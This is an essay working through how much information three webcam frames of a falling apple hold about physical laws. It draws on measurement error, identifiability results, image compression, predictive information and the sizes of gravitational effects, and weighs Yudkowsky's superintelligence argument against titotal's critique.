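Real measurements have errors, partly because of shot noise, the random variation caused by light arriving as separate photons. Software can still locate the apple's centre to a fraction of a pixel, because the outline crosses many pixels and their errors partly average out. Suppose each frame has an independent error of 0.1 pixel. The middle position counts double in the second difference, so the combined error is 0.1 × √(1² + 2² + 1²), or 0.24 pixel. That is about 4 per cent of 5.9 pixels, so the three frames give an acceleration of 9.8 ± 0.4 metres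 per second per second. With an error of one pixel per frame, the uncertainty would be about 42 per cent.

A faster camera increases the uncertainty. At 60 frames a second, the second difference shrinks to a quarter of its size while the error stays the same, so the uncertainty rises to 17 per cent. At 240 frames a second, the second difference is less than a tenth of a pixel and disappears in the noise. At 10 frames a second, it is 53 pixels and the uncertainty falls below half a per cent. The amount of evidence three frames provide therefore depends heavily on the time between them.

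An error of four per cent is respectable for so little film, but the frames measure only one number. They can't test whether the acceleration is constant, because any three positions recorded at equal time intervals fit some constant acceleration exactly. Positions of 0, 7 and 9 pixels, for example, would fit a constant acceleration of −5 pixels per frame per frame just as well.

Testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame. If it is constant, the apple will be 49.0 mm below its starting point, or 26.5 pixels lower in the picture. But errors in the three earlier positions carry over into this prediction, so the gap between the predicted and measured positions has an uncertainty of about 0.45 pixel. For the gap to reach twice that, the acceleration would have to change by around 15 per cent between the first three frames and the last three. A fourth frame is therefore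 a weak test of a law, though it can rule out some wild alternatives.

In Yudkowsky's sequence, the superintelligence first notices that position varies with the square of the time. Three frames can show this if the apple is released at the first frame. Doubling the time then multiplies the distance by four, and with errors of 0.1 pixel the exponent comes out at 2.0 ± 0.06, which seems to me the strongest point in favor of three frames. But the result depends on the moment of release. If the person lets go halfway between the first and second frames, the positions are 0, 1.4 and 12.3 mm. Someone who assumed a release at the first frame would conclude that distance grows as the time to the power 3.2. The second difference would give an acceleration of 8.6 m/s² instead of 9.8, and nothing in the three positions would reveal either error.

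titotal accepts that the next couple of frames would make constant acceleration more and more probable, but argues that the returns then diminish quickly, and asks what frame 21 adds to the first 20. For the value of the acceleration, the returns hold up rather well. Under the same assumptions, four frames reduce the uncertainty from 4 per cent to 1.7, and ten reduce it to 0.15, because the apple has more time to depart from a straight-line motion. By the bottom of a two-metre fall, air resistance would lower the acceleration of a typical apple by about 3 per cent, which twenty frames could plausibly reveal. (At that precision, distortion by the lens and uneven timing of the frames may matter more than random error.) titotal is nonetheless right about the larger point, since most of this extra precision goes into a number that the reasoner already had.

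### Pixels, metres and seconds

The film itself gives the acceleration as 5.9 pixels per frame per frame. To convert this into ordinary units, the reasoner needs calibration, outside information about how many metres a pixel covers and how many seconds separate the frames:

5.9 pixels × (1/540 metre per pixel) × (30 frames per second)² ≈ 9.8 metres per second per second

The calculated acceleration depends on the square of the frame rate, so a reasoner that assumed 60 frames per second when the camera recorded 30 would get a value four times too large. In *IRIS* (2026), a benchmark of 240 laboratory videos for testing programs that estimate physical constants from video, Khanbayov, Barhdadi and colleagues set the time step to match the camera because a mismatch would bias every estimate.

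Falling bodies accelerate on the Moon at about a sixth of the rate on Earth, and a camera there taking 12 frames a second would record the apple at the same three positions in the picture. A camera running at the original frame rate would also record those positions if it filmed a one-tenth scale model from a tenth of the distance in a world with a tenth of Earth's gravity.

Pixels and frames are sufficient units for predicting the fourth frame. A reasoner could also measure distance in apple widths. An apple 8 centimetres wide covers about 43 pixels, so the acceleration is 0.14 apple widths per frame per frame. But to compare this fall with anything outside the picture, the reasoner has to know how large apples are, and it can't know that if it has seen nothing else.

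The example also assumed that the apple keeps its distance from the camera. If that distance can change, the apple's position has three coordinates, and each frame gives only two. *3D Trajectory Reconstruction of Moving Points Based on a Monocular Camera* (2025) counts the equations for a moving camera whose position is known. N images give 2N equations, and a path with constant acceleration has nine unknowns, three each for the starting position, starting velocity and acceleration. Solving for them takes at least five frames, since three frames give only six equations. If the camera stands still, more frames cannot determine the overall scale, because doubling every distance from the lens, along with the apple's size and acceleration, would produce the same pictures.

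People who measure speeds with one camera therefore use something of known size for scale. *Monocular Badminton Speed Estimation with Air Drag and Court Geometry* (2026) uses the lines of the court, because the same movement in the image could come from a near, slow shuttlecock or a distant, fast one. *Gravity-Aware Monocular 3D Human-Object Reconstruction* (2021) instead uses the known strength of gravity and the camera's known focal length to recover the path of a thrown object in three dimensions. Either gravity or distance can be calculated from the same footage, but only if the other is already known.

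### What a single frame can add

A real frame takes time to record, though so far each has been treated as a single instant. If the shutter stays open for half of each interval, or 1/60 second, the apple smears over 2.9 pixels in the second frame and 5.9 in the third. The smear's length divided by the exposure time gives the apple's speed, but not whether it is moving up or down. Two blurred frames can therefore give an acceleration, and three give three positions and three speeds, enough for a rough test of constant acceleration without a fourth frame. The blur would also reveal the late release described above, because the apple in the second frame would be moving at half the expected speed.

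Acceleration slightly affects even a single blurred frame, because the apple spends a little more of the exposure near the top of the smear than near the bottom. In this example, the acceleration moves the apple at most a fifth of a pixel from where it would be at a steady speed. To use the blur, the reasoner must know the exposure time and the apple's shape. Without the shape, it could mistake a tall, stationary apple for a round, falling one. Blur also softens the apple's edges, which makes its position harder to measure.

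Many cheap cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another. Suppose the camera takes 1/60 second to go from the top row to the bottom. It then records the bottom of the apple about 0.7 millisecond after the top. By the third frame, the apple falls about a quarter of a pixel in that time, so its image is a quarter of a pixel too tall. This is a second clue to the speed, but a very faint one, and for a slow-moving apple it adds much less than the blur does. As the apple falls, it also appears in rows that the camera exposes later in each frame. Someone who ignored this delay would overestimate the acceleration by a little under 1 per cent.

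### When a video determines the constants of a law

The calculations above assume that vertical position is the right quantity to measure. A machine that starts from raw pixels has to work that out too, and an odd choice can produce a different law. If it tracks the square root of the distance fallen, for example, the distances of 0, 5.4 and 21.8 millimetres become about 0, 2.3 and 4.7. These values increase in equal steps, so in this coordinate the apple moves at a constant speed instead of accelerating.

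A different fall would expose the trick, but more frames of the same fall would not, because the square root of ½at² is always proportional to t. If somebody throws a second apple down from the same point at one metre per second, the square roots go up by 6.2 in the first interval and only 3.2 in the second. The odd coordinate gives a simple law for the first apple but a complicated one for the second.

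Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, published in June, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. They ask when the constants of a law are identifiable, meaning that the video would fix them uniquely if it were free of noise. They consider linear second-order equations of the form

z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0

where z is a position measured from a resting point, z′ is the velocity and z″ the acceleration. The constant γ₀ gives the strength of the pull back towards rest, and γ₁ gives the friction. A pendulum making small swings roughly obeys such an equation.

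In this set-up, a neural network turns each frame into a single number. Nobody specifies what this number should represent, so it may be any smooth function f of the true position. If the number also obeys an equation of the same form, with constants η₁ and η₀, could these constants differ from the true ones?

By the chain rule of calculus, the network's number has a velocity of f′(z)z′ and an acceleration of f″(z)(z′)² + f′(z)z″. Putting these into the network's equation and using the true law to eliminate z″ gives, for a body passing position u at velocity v,

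f″(u)v² + (η₁ − γ₁)f′(u)v + [η₀f(u) − γ₀uf′(u)] = 0

At any one position, this is a quadratic equation in v. A quadratic has at most two roots unless all its coefficients are zero. So if the body passes the same position at three different velocities, all three coefficients must be zero. The first gives f″ = 0. If this holds over a range of positions, f is a straight-line function there, and the network's number can differ from the true position only in scale and starting point (the theorem excludes a network that gives the same number for every frame). The second coefficient then gives η₁ = γ₁, and the third gives η₀ = γ₀.

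One long clip can supply the three velocities if the motion is underdamped, meaning that the body swings back and forth less and less widely. It might pass a point near the middle quickly to the right, then a little more slowly to the left, then more slowly still to the right. Wang and colleagues prove that two full periods always suffice, and in one simulation just over one period was enough. With heavier friction, the body returns to rest without swinging and passes any position at most twice. Without friction, it swings for ever but passes each position at only two velocities, one in each direction. In both cases, three separate trajectories can provide the missing velocities.

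In a simulation with heavier friction, the true values of γ₀ and γ₁ were both 4. Three clips that met the condition gave estimates of 4.02 and 4.04, while three that did not gave 2.35 and 2.76. In the frictionless case, long clips still gave accurate values, which is better than the theorem guarantees, because the program works with sampled frames. The condition is sufficient to determine the constants, but a video that fails it may still determine them.

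An apple in a single fall passes each height once, so three frames of one fall are a long way from meeting the condition. If the reasoner already knew that the acceleration was constant, the middle term of the quadratic would drop out and two different speeds at each height would be enough, but that would still require a second fall.

An ideal reasoner, however, can use more information from each frame than a single number. The apple stays 43 pixels tall as it falls when measured in ordinary pixel rows, but its height would change from frame to frame in the square-root coordinate. So a reasoner that favours objects of constant shape would have a good reason to prefer the ordinary coordinate after a single fall. The theorem describes what a particular kind of program needs, and it seems wrong to treat it as a limit on every possible mind.

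In an appendix, Wang and colleagues add a constant term g to the equation to represent a steady pull, and show that the video alone cannot determine its value. In pure free fall, doubling the network's scale doubles g and fits every frame equally well. A video with known frame times therefore can't give a falling apple's acceleration in metres per second squared, although it can show how fast a pendulum swings, because the pendulum's γ₀ and γ₁ don't change with the scale.

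### Laws with curves in them

In September, largely the same team extended the theorem to nonlinear laws, in which the pull need not be proportional to the displacement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video*, show that with three velocities at each position, the network's number must still be a straight-line function of the true one, provided the law has no velocity-squared term. Whether the constants are then identifiable depends on the law. A spring that stiffens as it stretches has an extra term βz³ in its equation. If the network's scale is twice the true one, β comes out at a quarter of its true value, but with the correct sign. One known displacement removes the ambiguity.

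Air resistance on a fast-moving body grows roughly as the square of its speed, and so does the f″v² term that a distorted coordinate produces, so this method cannot separate the two when the body moves in only one direction. Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated videos of a cart on a spring. When the training videos showed the cart passing each position at six speeds in one direction, the network tracked position to within about 1 per cent, but its typical error in the drag was 45 per cent. With only two speeds but both directions, the drag error fell to 1.3 per cent. A program of this kind would therefore learn more about air resistance from one apple tossed upwards than from any number of dropped ones.

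They also filmed real falling balls. For the side view, they trained on six videos at a time, two from each of three release heights between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. Each clip had 5 to 11 frames at about 60 frames a second. The ball's diameter, 6.7 centimetres or 88 pixels, provided the scale. Over 25 training runs, the estimate of gravity was 9.37 ± 0.77 metres per second per second. By the arithmetic used for the apple, someone who could locate the ball to a tenth of a pixel could measure gravity to within about 7 per cent from three frames of that camera's video. The program did no better with dozens of frames than a careful person might with three. However, the balls left visible trails, and a tenth of a pixel may be optimistic.

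In the overhead view, the ball hardly moves across the picture, and its height shows up only as a change in size. The radius of the ball's image is inversely proportional to the ball's distance from the lens, so the radius obeys a more complicated law than the height does, with a term in the square of the velocity. The team gave the program a family of laws that contained such a term and let it learn the coefficient, which should ideally be 2 and came out as 2.07. The program could then undo the distortion and recover a coordinate that was nearly linear in height. After the team used the release heights to set the scale, the estimate of gravity was 10.15 ± 0.03.

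The small uncertainty is misleading because it describes how much five training runs on the same 14 videos (247 frames) differed from one another. The estimate misses the true value of 9.81 by more than ten times that amount. The main result also came from runs in which the coefficient started at 2, its ideal value. Across different sets of training videos and starting values, average estimates of gravity ranged from 8.67 to 10.73.

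### How much the programs knew beforehand

In both papers, the researchers choose the family of equations in advance, so the program only estimates the constants and doesn't have to discover a law. They also supply the frame times and use far more than three frames. The results are good evidence that a program can determine physical constants from pixels under the right conditions, but little evidence that three frames would suggest the equations themselves.

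Experiments with IRIS show how easily such knowledge can be mistaken for discovery. An earlier program seemed to recover gravity perfectly from some videos of falling balls. Khanbayov and colleagues found that the program's starting value for gravity was 9.81 and that a bug had kept that value from changing.

With the bug fixed, they ran the program on their own high-resolution videos of a dropping ball, filmed at 60 frames a second. The average estimates of gravity were 8.8 for drops of half a metre, 7.6 for one metre and 6.0 for a metre and a half. Part of the error may arise because the program, for the sake of uniformity, fits the equation of a damped spring to the falling ball and calculates gravity from the spring's stiffness. In another comparison in the same paper, the average error was only 0.21 when the program fitted clips one at a time. The figures are probably better evidence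 of how unstable the program is than of how much information the videos contain.

Khanbayov and colleagues also ran a test that was closer to choosing a law. They showed an older vision-and-language model (a system that answers questions about images) frames from 90 videos and asked which of six kinds of motion each one showed. It chose correctly for 54 per cent of the videos from one frame, 67 per cent from three and 73 per cent from five. Random guessing would give about 17 per cent. The second and third frames helped, but the three frames came from the beginning, middle and end of each clip rather than from successive instants, and the model had already learned a great deal about the world. Even with five frames, it failed on all 15 videos of a ball falling away from an overhead camera, and mistook ten of them for a pendulum.

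## How many bits the images hold and how many concern physics

A program that tracks a falling ball reduces each frame to a position or two and ignores the rest of the picture. A webcam frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains 49,766,400 bits. That is nearly twelve times as many as the First Grid in *That Alien Message*, which a civilisation spent ten years studying. Three frames contain 149 million bits. If a law of physics takes only a few thousand bits to write down, three frames can seem more than enough to find it.

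### The argument from abundance

Under Yudkowsky's bound, one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A reasoner that always reached this limit would need only 8,000 bits to pick one hypothesis out of 2^8000 equally probable ones. The commenter who guessed that general relativity fits into a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, had roughly this comparison in mind. Three frames hold almost 19,000 times as many bits, so the reasoner could waste nearly all of them and still have enough.

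The useful bits don't have to be obvious, either. Yudkowsky argues, correctly, that for a mind with infinite computing power, any digit with "the tiniest correlation" to some feature of its environment provides information about that feature. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, a digit that agrees with the right answer 51 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance, carries about 0.0003 bits of information about it. If every digit in a frame carried that much information about the laws of physics, and none repeated information from the others, one frame would provide about 14,000 bits.

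However, the information in a weak clue scales with the square of its strength. If the digits agree 50.01 per cent of the time, the same fifty million digits together provide less than 1.5 bits. The argument therefore depends on how strongly the pixels correlate with the laws, which can't be determined by counting pixels.

### What the sensor measures

Only a third of the fifty million bits are measurements. Most colour cameras have a red, green or blue filter in front of each pixel of the sensor, usually in a repeating square of two green, one red and one blue. Software then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. *Information-driven design of imaging systems* (Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues, 2024) describes this step, which is called demosaicing. A sensor with one pixel for each pixel of the picture supplies 2,073,600 values per frame, or 16.6 million bits at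 eight bits each. An ideal reasoner that worked out the demosaicing recipe could recompute the other 33 million bits from those values.

Some of what the sensor measures is shot noise, the random variation in how many photons reach a pixel from one exposure to the next, even under a perfectly steady lamp. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the typical variation is √N. Suppose a pixel's value rises evenly from 0 to 255 as the number of photons goes from 0 to 8,000. A mid-grey pixel then receives about 4,000 photons, give or take 63, and 63 photons correspond to two grey levels. The sensor's electronics add more noise.

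No compression program can shrink this noise, because nothing else in the picture predicts it. Pence, Seaman and White (2009), in *Lossless Astronomical Image Compression and the Effects of Noise*, give a formula for the information content of bell-shaped noise with a typical variation of σ grey levels:

noise bits per value ≈ log₂ σ + 2.05

For noise of two grey levels, this gives about 3 bits per value. Noise of that size scatters a value over roughly eight levels, and it takes three bits to specify one of eight. (The paper uses a constant of 1.79 for its own measurements, which would give 2.8 bits.) Demosaicing creates no new randomness, so the total noise is 3 bits times the number of values the sensor measured, or about 6.3 million bits per frame. Multiplying by all 6.2 million colour values in the finished frame would overstate the total at 19 million bits.

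When Pence and colleagues compressed real telescope images, the amount of background noise predicted the size of the compressed files very closely. The stars and faint galaxies that the telescope was built to observe accounted for almost none of the bits, because they covered so little of the picture.

titotal makes a similar point with a more extreme example. In a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera provides little more information than the camera for a Game Boy, a hand-held games console from 1989. At 24 bits per pixel, the better camera's picture takes up 9.6 billion bits. Astronomers do take pictures without light, called bias frames, to record what the electronics contribute. The same team's manual for its compression software, the *Fpack and Funpack User's Guide* (2011), notes that bias frames compress better than long exposures of the sky, since fewer photons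 mean less shot noise. They still don't compress to nothing. So the lens-cap picture could contain a huge number of bits that no program can compress, and none of them would be about the room.

A film of an apple is better for deducing physics than a film of a lens cap. The lens cap example shows only that a large number of bits does not guarantee information about any particular subject.

### What compression removes

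Repetition, like noise, is a reason to discount the raw bit count. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a program can predict each pixel from those before it and store only the errors. Two recent papers measured how much this shrinks ordinary photographs when the program must reproduce every pixel exactly. *Entropy Is Invariant, Codelength Is Not* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared standard formats such as PNG and JPEG XL with programs based on neural networks. *RAWIC* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network on finished photographs and on raw sensor data. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) gives sizes for ordinary JPEG files, which do not preserve every pixel. The table applies the rates from all three to a single webcam frame.

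| Form of the picture | Bits per pixel | Bits in a 1920 × 1080 frame |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 24 | 50 million |
| PNG, exact | 11.7 to 13.5 | 24 to 28 million |
| JPEG XL, exact | 7.2 to 8.7 | 15 to 18 million |
| Neural network, exact (Zheng and colleagues) | 6.4 to 8.5 | 13 to 18 million |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 2.5 | 5.2 million |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 1.1 | 2.2 million |

The better lossless compression methods remove two-thirds or more of the raw bits even from detailed pictures like the test photographs. A photograph of an apple in front of a plain wall would take fewer bits.

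These file sizes are upper limits on the information in the pictures. For example, Li and colleagues rewrote the colours in another form from which a program can recover the originals exactly, so the rewriting could not change how much information the picture contains. Together with a step that stores only the differences from a small, coarse copy of the picture, it still cut their files from 2.79 to 2.55 bits per colour value. An ideal reasoner might find far shorter descriptions than any existing program does, especially if a computer generated the film.

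Real photographs may contain little structure that existing compression methods don't already exploit. On raw data with 12 or 14 bits per value, Zheng and colleagues still needed between 5.1 and 7.8 bits, and their neural network saved only 7.7 per cent on average compared with JPEG XL, a conventional format. Because such different methods gave such similar results, much of what remains is probably noise, though both methods could be missing the same structure.

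Webcams usually apply lossy compression, which permanently discards part of the picture. JPEG divides the image into small blocks, describes each as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds off the strengths of the waves, most heavily for fine detail. At quality 80 the whole frame takes 2.2 million bits, about a third of what the noise alone would need. The file therefore cannot contain most of the noise, and any signal fainter than the noise has probably been lost too. This weakens the argument from tiny correlations, which depends on those faint signals. The remaining bits are partly redundant, since a newer program can shrink such a file by a further 19 per cent without changing what it encodes, according to *The JPEG XL Image Coding System*.

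Compression also makes a file harder to read for someone who doesn't know the format. The characters in *That Alien Message* can tell from the first 96 digits that the message is uncompressed, because the second group of 32 differs from the first in only seven places. A well-compressed file looks much more like random digits, and a reasoner has to work out how to decode it before seeing any picture. titotal assumes that the AI can somehow see the images, but adds that this is by no means guaranteed.

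Successive frames repeat each other even more than neighbouring pixels do. In the film described earlier, the apple is 43 pixels wide and covers about 1,450 pixels, or 0.07 per cent of the frame. Between the first two frames it drops 2.9 pixels and uncovers about 125 pixels of wall. Between the next two it uncovers about 380. If the lighting is steady, everything else in the second and third frames either repeats the first frame or is new noise.

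### Information about what?

Images still hold a large number of bits after the noise is subtracted, and Pinkard and colleagues have a method for estimating how many. They fit a statistical model to a collection of images to estimate the total information, including noise, then subtract the part due to noise to get the information the images carry about the scene. In simulations, this estimate was a good guide to how well software could reconstruct a colour photograph from different arrangements of filters.

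In one test, the total information captured by cameras without ordinary lenses did not reliably predict how well software could sort objects into ten classes from their pictures. Choosing one of ten equally likely classes takes 3.3 bits, and the pictures carried roughly a hundred times the information needed for perfect sorting. The software still made mistakes, and some camera designs did better than others that captured a similar total. So even a hundredfold surplus of information about the objects did not guarantee that the pictures contained the right information, or that the software could extract it.

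A law of physics is harder to learn than a class of object because it is a pattern in how things behave rather than a feature of how one thing looks. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* separates such patterns from the rest using a program that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit. Of all such programs, it is the one that minimises its own length plus the number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. The program's length is the "epiplexity", or structural information, and those additional bits are the random information. Nobody can search through all the possible programs, so the researchers trained neural networks and estimated how much information the networks had absorbed.

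More than 99 per cent of the information in CIFAR-5M, a large collection of small pictures, was random, mostly the unpredictable values of individual pixels. Text and records of chess games contained more structure. In a separate estimate for much larger collections, video had less random information and less structure than still images at the same resolution, probably because its frames repeat each other.

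These figures come from vast collections of pictures, not from three frames, and a more powerful observer might find patterns where these networks found only noise. But the structural 1 per cent includes more than physics, such as what horses and lorries look like.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that a limited observer may also find the wrong patterns. The researchers trained networks to predict a cellular automaton with a single row of cells several steps ahead. With modest computing power, the best network predicted the final state directly, using a growing set of rules about which shapes travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a network that computed each step in turn suddenly did better and had a much shorter description, probably because it had learned the actual rule. A machine watching apples might likewise learn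 rules about apples that predict them well, instead of the true laws, which are shorter to state but take too long to run. The researchers expect such sudden simplification to be uncommon with natural data, where more computing power generally reveals more structure.

### What the apple's position is worth

A law of motion makes a film shorter to describe because a reasoner that can predict the apple's position doesn't have to store it. The most bits a law could save is a rough ceiling on how much the film can favour it. Suppose the reasoner can locate the apple's centre to the nearest quarter of a pixel. The picture is 1,080 pixels high, so there are 1,080/0.25 = 4,320 possible heights, and storing one takes log₂ 4,320, or about 12 bits. The sideways position takes about 13 bits because the picture is wider. A law that predicted both perfectly would save about 25 bits per frame.

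But a law of constant acceleration needs a starting height, a starting velocity and an acceleration. The first three heights determine these constants, and specifying the constants takes about as many bits as storing the heights, so the reasoner saves nothing. The fourth frame is the first that the law can predict, and with the errors assumed in the previous section the saving is about 9 bits instead of 12.

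If the reasoner assumes that the apple starts from rest at the first frame, it needs only two constants for the height, and the law can predict the height in the third frame. The apple also falls straight down, so the reasoner can predict its sideways position in the second and third frames from the first. At the maximum rate, these predictions save 12 + 13 + 13 = 38 bits by the third frame.

The third frame can favor acceleration over constant speed by only a little more than 12 bits, because a rival hypothesis can keep constant speed for the first two frames and list the third height as an exception. Storing that height takes about 12 bits, and marking it as an exception takes a few more. The same limit applies to the evidence any law can gain from a single frame over a rival that includes such exceptions. Without exceptions, the evidence would be much stronger. A constant speed puts the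 apple 5.9 pixels too high in the third frame, about 24 times the measurement error, which counts against constant speed by more than 400 bits if the errors follow a bell curve exactly. Even the 12-bit figure overstates the law's advantage, because it assumes a rival on which the apple could be anywhere. A reasoner that expects the apple to be within 20 pixels of its last position needs only about 7 bits to store its height.

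Thirty-eight bits may be enough to offset the length of a rule as short as "the second difference stays the same", at least in a language with built-in arithmetic, but it is far less than 8,000 bits. A film of the whole two-metre fall would have 20 frames with the apple in view, and the same calculation gives about 450 bits. About eighteen such films would reach 8,000.

Even so, eighteen films would not be enough. The rule of constant acceleration predicts all of those positions too, so it saves the same bits and is much shorter. A longer law is justified only if the extra bits it saves over its best rival exceed its extra length. For an apple falling two metres, the laws of Newton and Einstein predict practically the same motion as the short rule, so they save almost no extra bits. This seems to me the main weakness in the argument from abundance.

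The estimate covers only the motion. A complete physics would also have to explain light, colour and the solidity of apples, and might save bits there.

### What the rest of the picture supports

The apple's surface provides far more bits than its position. Suppose its skin is detailed enough to take 7 bits per pixel to store from scratch. If the reasoner treats the apple as one object that has moved, it can copy the pixels from the previous frame and store only the differences due to noise. This takes about 3.5 bits per pixel, rather than the 3 needed for one frame's noise, because both frames are noisy. The saving is 3.5 bits for each of 1,450 pixels, or about 5,000 bits per frame. By the third frame, treating the red patch as one moving object saves about 10,000 bits in total, more than 250 times the most that a law of motion could save. If a close-up showed the apple 800 pixels wide,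 the saving would be over 1.7 million bits per frame.

These bits are evidence for objects and, with a little rotation, for a third dimension. In titotal's sketch of how this could work with two images, points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its edge, some markings vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other, and nothing of the kind happens outside the patch. If the 800-pixel apple turns five degrees about a vertical axis, a mark in the centre moves about 35 pixels sideways, a mark halfway to the edge moves about 30, and marks at the edge hardly move.

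Suppose the reasoner divides the apple into 500 small patches and stores a sideways shift for each. At 7 bits per shift, this takes 3,500 bits. Alternatively, it can describe a turning ball with six numbers: two for the position of its centre, one for its radius, two for the direction of its axis and one for the angle. At 12 bits each, these take 72 bits. The reasoner also needs a program that turns a solid ball into a flat picture. One commenter on LessWrong pointed to a 64-byte (512-bit) ray tracer, which makes pictures by following rays of light through a scene. On these figures, the solid-ball description is nearly 3,000 bits shorter after two frames.

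That calculation probably underestimates the bits needed, since a real apple is lumpy and a better ray tracer would be longer. The commenter also suspected that describing a whole scene in three dimensions might take more bits than the compressed picture. Another participant disagreed, but accepted that the argument would fail if this were true, and pointed out that existing methods could test it, though nobody in the exchange had done so.

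Shading may reveal a third dimension even earlier. One critic argued in the comments on titotal's post that a single image would be enough, because the dents in an apple catch the light on the opposite side from the bumps. That is plausible for an ideal reasoner, since the shadows in all the dents follow the same rule.

Both sides of the debate accept much of this. titotal says that the first image provides a gigantic amount of information, that two images could reveal objects in three dimensions, and that three could show that movement need not be steady. The two sides disagree about whether such rapid progress would continue from objects and space to gravitation.

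### Diminishing returns

titotal thinks it would not, and warns against extrapolating from the first few frames. How quickly the returns diminish depends on what the reasoner is measuring.

If every frame measures something in the same way, such as the brightness of a spot on the wall, averaging n frames reduces the noise by a factor of √n. The nth frame therefore adds exactly ½ log₂(n/(n − 1)) bits to what the reasoner knows about the brightness. The second frame adds half a bit, the third 0.29 of a bit, the 21st 0.035, and the 2,001st less than 0.0004.

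Frames four to ten add nearly 5 bits of precision to the estimate of the apple's acceleration, where returns diminish more slowly. Frame 21 would show an empty wall, since by then the apple has fallen out of the picture.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, prove a more general result. They define predictive information as the amount that past observations reveal about future ones. If a fixed rule with K unknown constants generates the data, then over a long series of N observations the predictive information grows as

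(K/2) × log₂ N

while the total amount of data grows in proportion to N. The useful share of the data therefore shrinks towards zero. With three constants, for example, going from three observations to 3,000 adds about 15 bits of predictive information. Over the same number of frames, the webcam would record about 19 billion bits of noise. Their formula assumes that later observations are no more revealing than earlier ones, so a falling apple would do somewhat better while it remained in view, but the growth would still be logarithmic.

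The same paper describes a case more favourable to Yudkowsky. When no finite list of constants can describe the possible rules, predictive information can grow much faster, as a power of N, because longer observation keeps revealing new patterns. A busy street or a garden on a windy day may be closer to this case than an apple in front of a wall. But the result concerns long observation, and it doesn't show that any of the new patterns would be fundamental laws.

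Yudkowsky was therefore right to expect most of the value to come from the first few frames. A reasoner trying to find out why the apple accelerates would learn more from watching something else than from watching more of the same fall.

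## From a falling apple to Newton's law of gravitation

Watching something else matters because a falling apple shows so little of Newton's law of gravitation. Even if the reasoner is already sure that the apple accelerates downwards at a constant rate, it still has to infer that the acceleration comes from a mutual attraction, that this attraction is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and that it acts between every pair of bodies, including two apples.

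For a short fall, all of this reduces to a = GM/r². An observer could measure a from the film, but not G, M or r. The film would look the same on a planet with half the Earth's radius and a quarter of its mass, or in a world where G was a million times larger and the Earth a million times lighter. Many laws that don't contain G, M or r at all would also produce the same film.

### Other laws that fit the same fall

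titotal lists some of these laws. The pull on an apple might be the same everywhere, with no source and no dependence on distance. The camera might be aboard a spaceship that accelerates at a constant rate, so that the floor rushes up to meet a floating apple. The ground might exert a force on everything above it. Attraction to the ground might depend on an unseen property, much as electrical attraction depends on charge. Objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. And even if masses do attract each other, the force might fall off as the cube of the distance, or not at all.

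A second apple, twice as heavy as the first, would help with some of these. If the ground exerted the same force on every object, the heavier apple would accelerate half as fast, a difference large enough to detect in even three frames. When the two apples fall at the same rate, a reasoner that can guess their masses from their sizes can rule out an equal force on everything. This leaves a force proportional to the falling object's mass, which is part of Newton's law.

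The footage is also consistent with a force that acts on a charge-like property instead of mass, provided that apples carry this property in proportion to their mass. They might well do so, since all apples are made of much the same material. To distinguish the two ideas, the reasoner would have to watch different materials fall, such as stone and wood.

### The size of the missing effects

Each remaining rival makes at least one prediction that differs from Newton's law, so they could be distinguished with a good enough film. The table gives four effects that Newton's law predicts when two 0.1-kilogram apples, half a metre apart, fall two metres in front of the webcam described earlier. That camera locates an apple to within about 0.1 pixel.

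| Predicted effect | Size | Size in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's pull strengthens on the way down, so each apple falls slightly further | 2 × 10⁻⁷ m | 1 × 10⁻⁴ pixel |
| Both apples head for the Earth's centre, so they draw closer together | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ m | 8 × 10⁻⁵ pixel |
| The apples attract each other | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ m | 6 × 10⁻⁹ pixel |
| The Earth rises to meet an apple | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ m | 2 × 10⁻²³ pixel |

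Only the first effect could reveal how the pull depends on distance. The Earth's centre is about 6.4 million metres away, so one metre of height changes the pull by about 3 parts in 10 million under an inverse-square law, nearly 5 parts in 10 million under an inverse-cube law, and zero if the pull is constant. Three frames give the acceleration only to within 4 per cent, which is more than 100,000 times too coarse to distinguish these laws even over a full metre. The apple falls only two centimetres in three frames, so the change in pull is about 50 times smaller still.

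The second effect could distinguish a planet from an accelerating spaceship. In the ship, the two apples would fall along parallel lines, but on Earth their paths converge very slightly.

The attraction between the apples is the most direct test of the idea that all masses attract. Newton's law gives a force of

G × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second per second. titotal's figure is 2 × 10⁻¹², apparently because the force never got divided by the mass, and two further figures in the post are wrong as a result. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, rather than the tenth of a nanometre that titotal gives. The time for two bodies to fall together from rest at a distance d is

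(π/2) × √(d³ / 2G(m₁ + m₂))

which comes to a little under 30 hours for these apples, alone in empty space, where titotal has five days. The corrections don't rescue the webcam, since 1.3 nanometres is still less than a millionth of a pixel.

If the errors were purely random, a reasoner could bring the uncertainty down to the size of the effect by averaging the change between the first and last positions over about 10¹⁵ films, or more than 20 million years of footage. But averaging removes only random errors. titotal points out that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the force between the apples. If two apples side by side disturb the air in a way that draws them together with even a billionth of the breeze's force, averaging more films will only give a more precise measurement of that disturbance. The apples' paths also converge towards the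 Earth's centre, which brings them together about 14,000 times as far as their attraction does.

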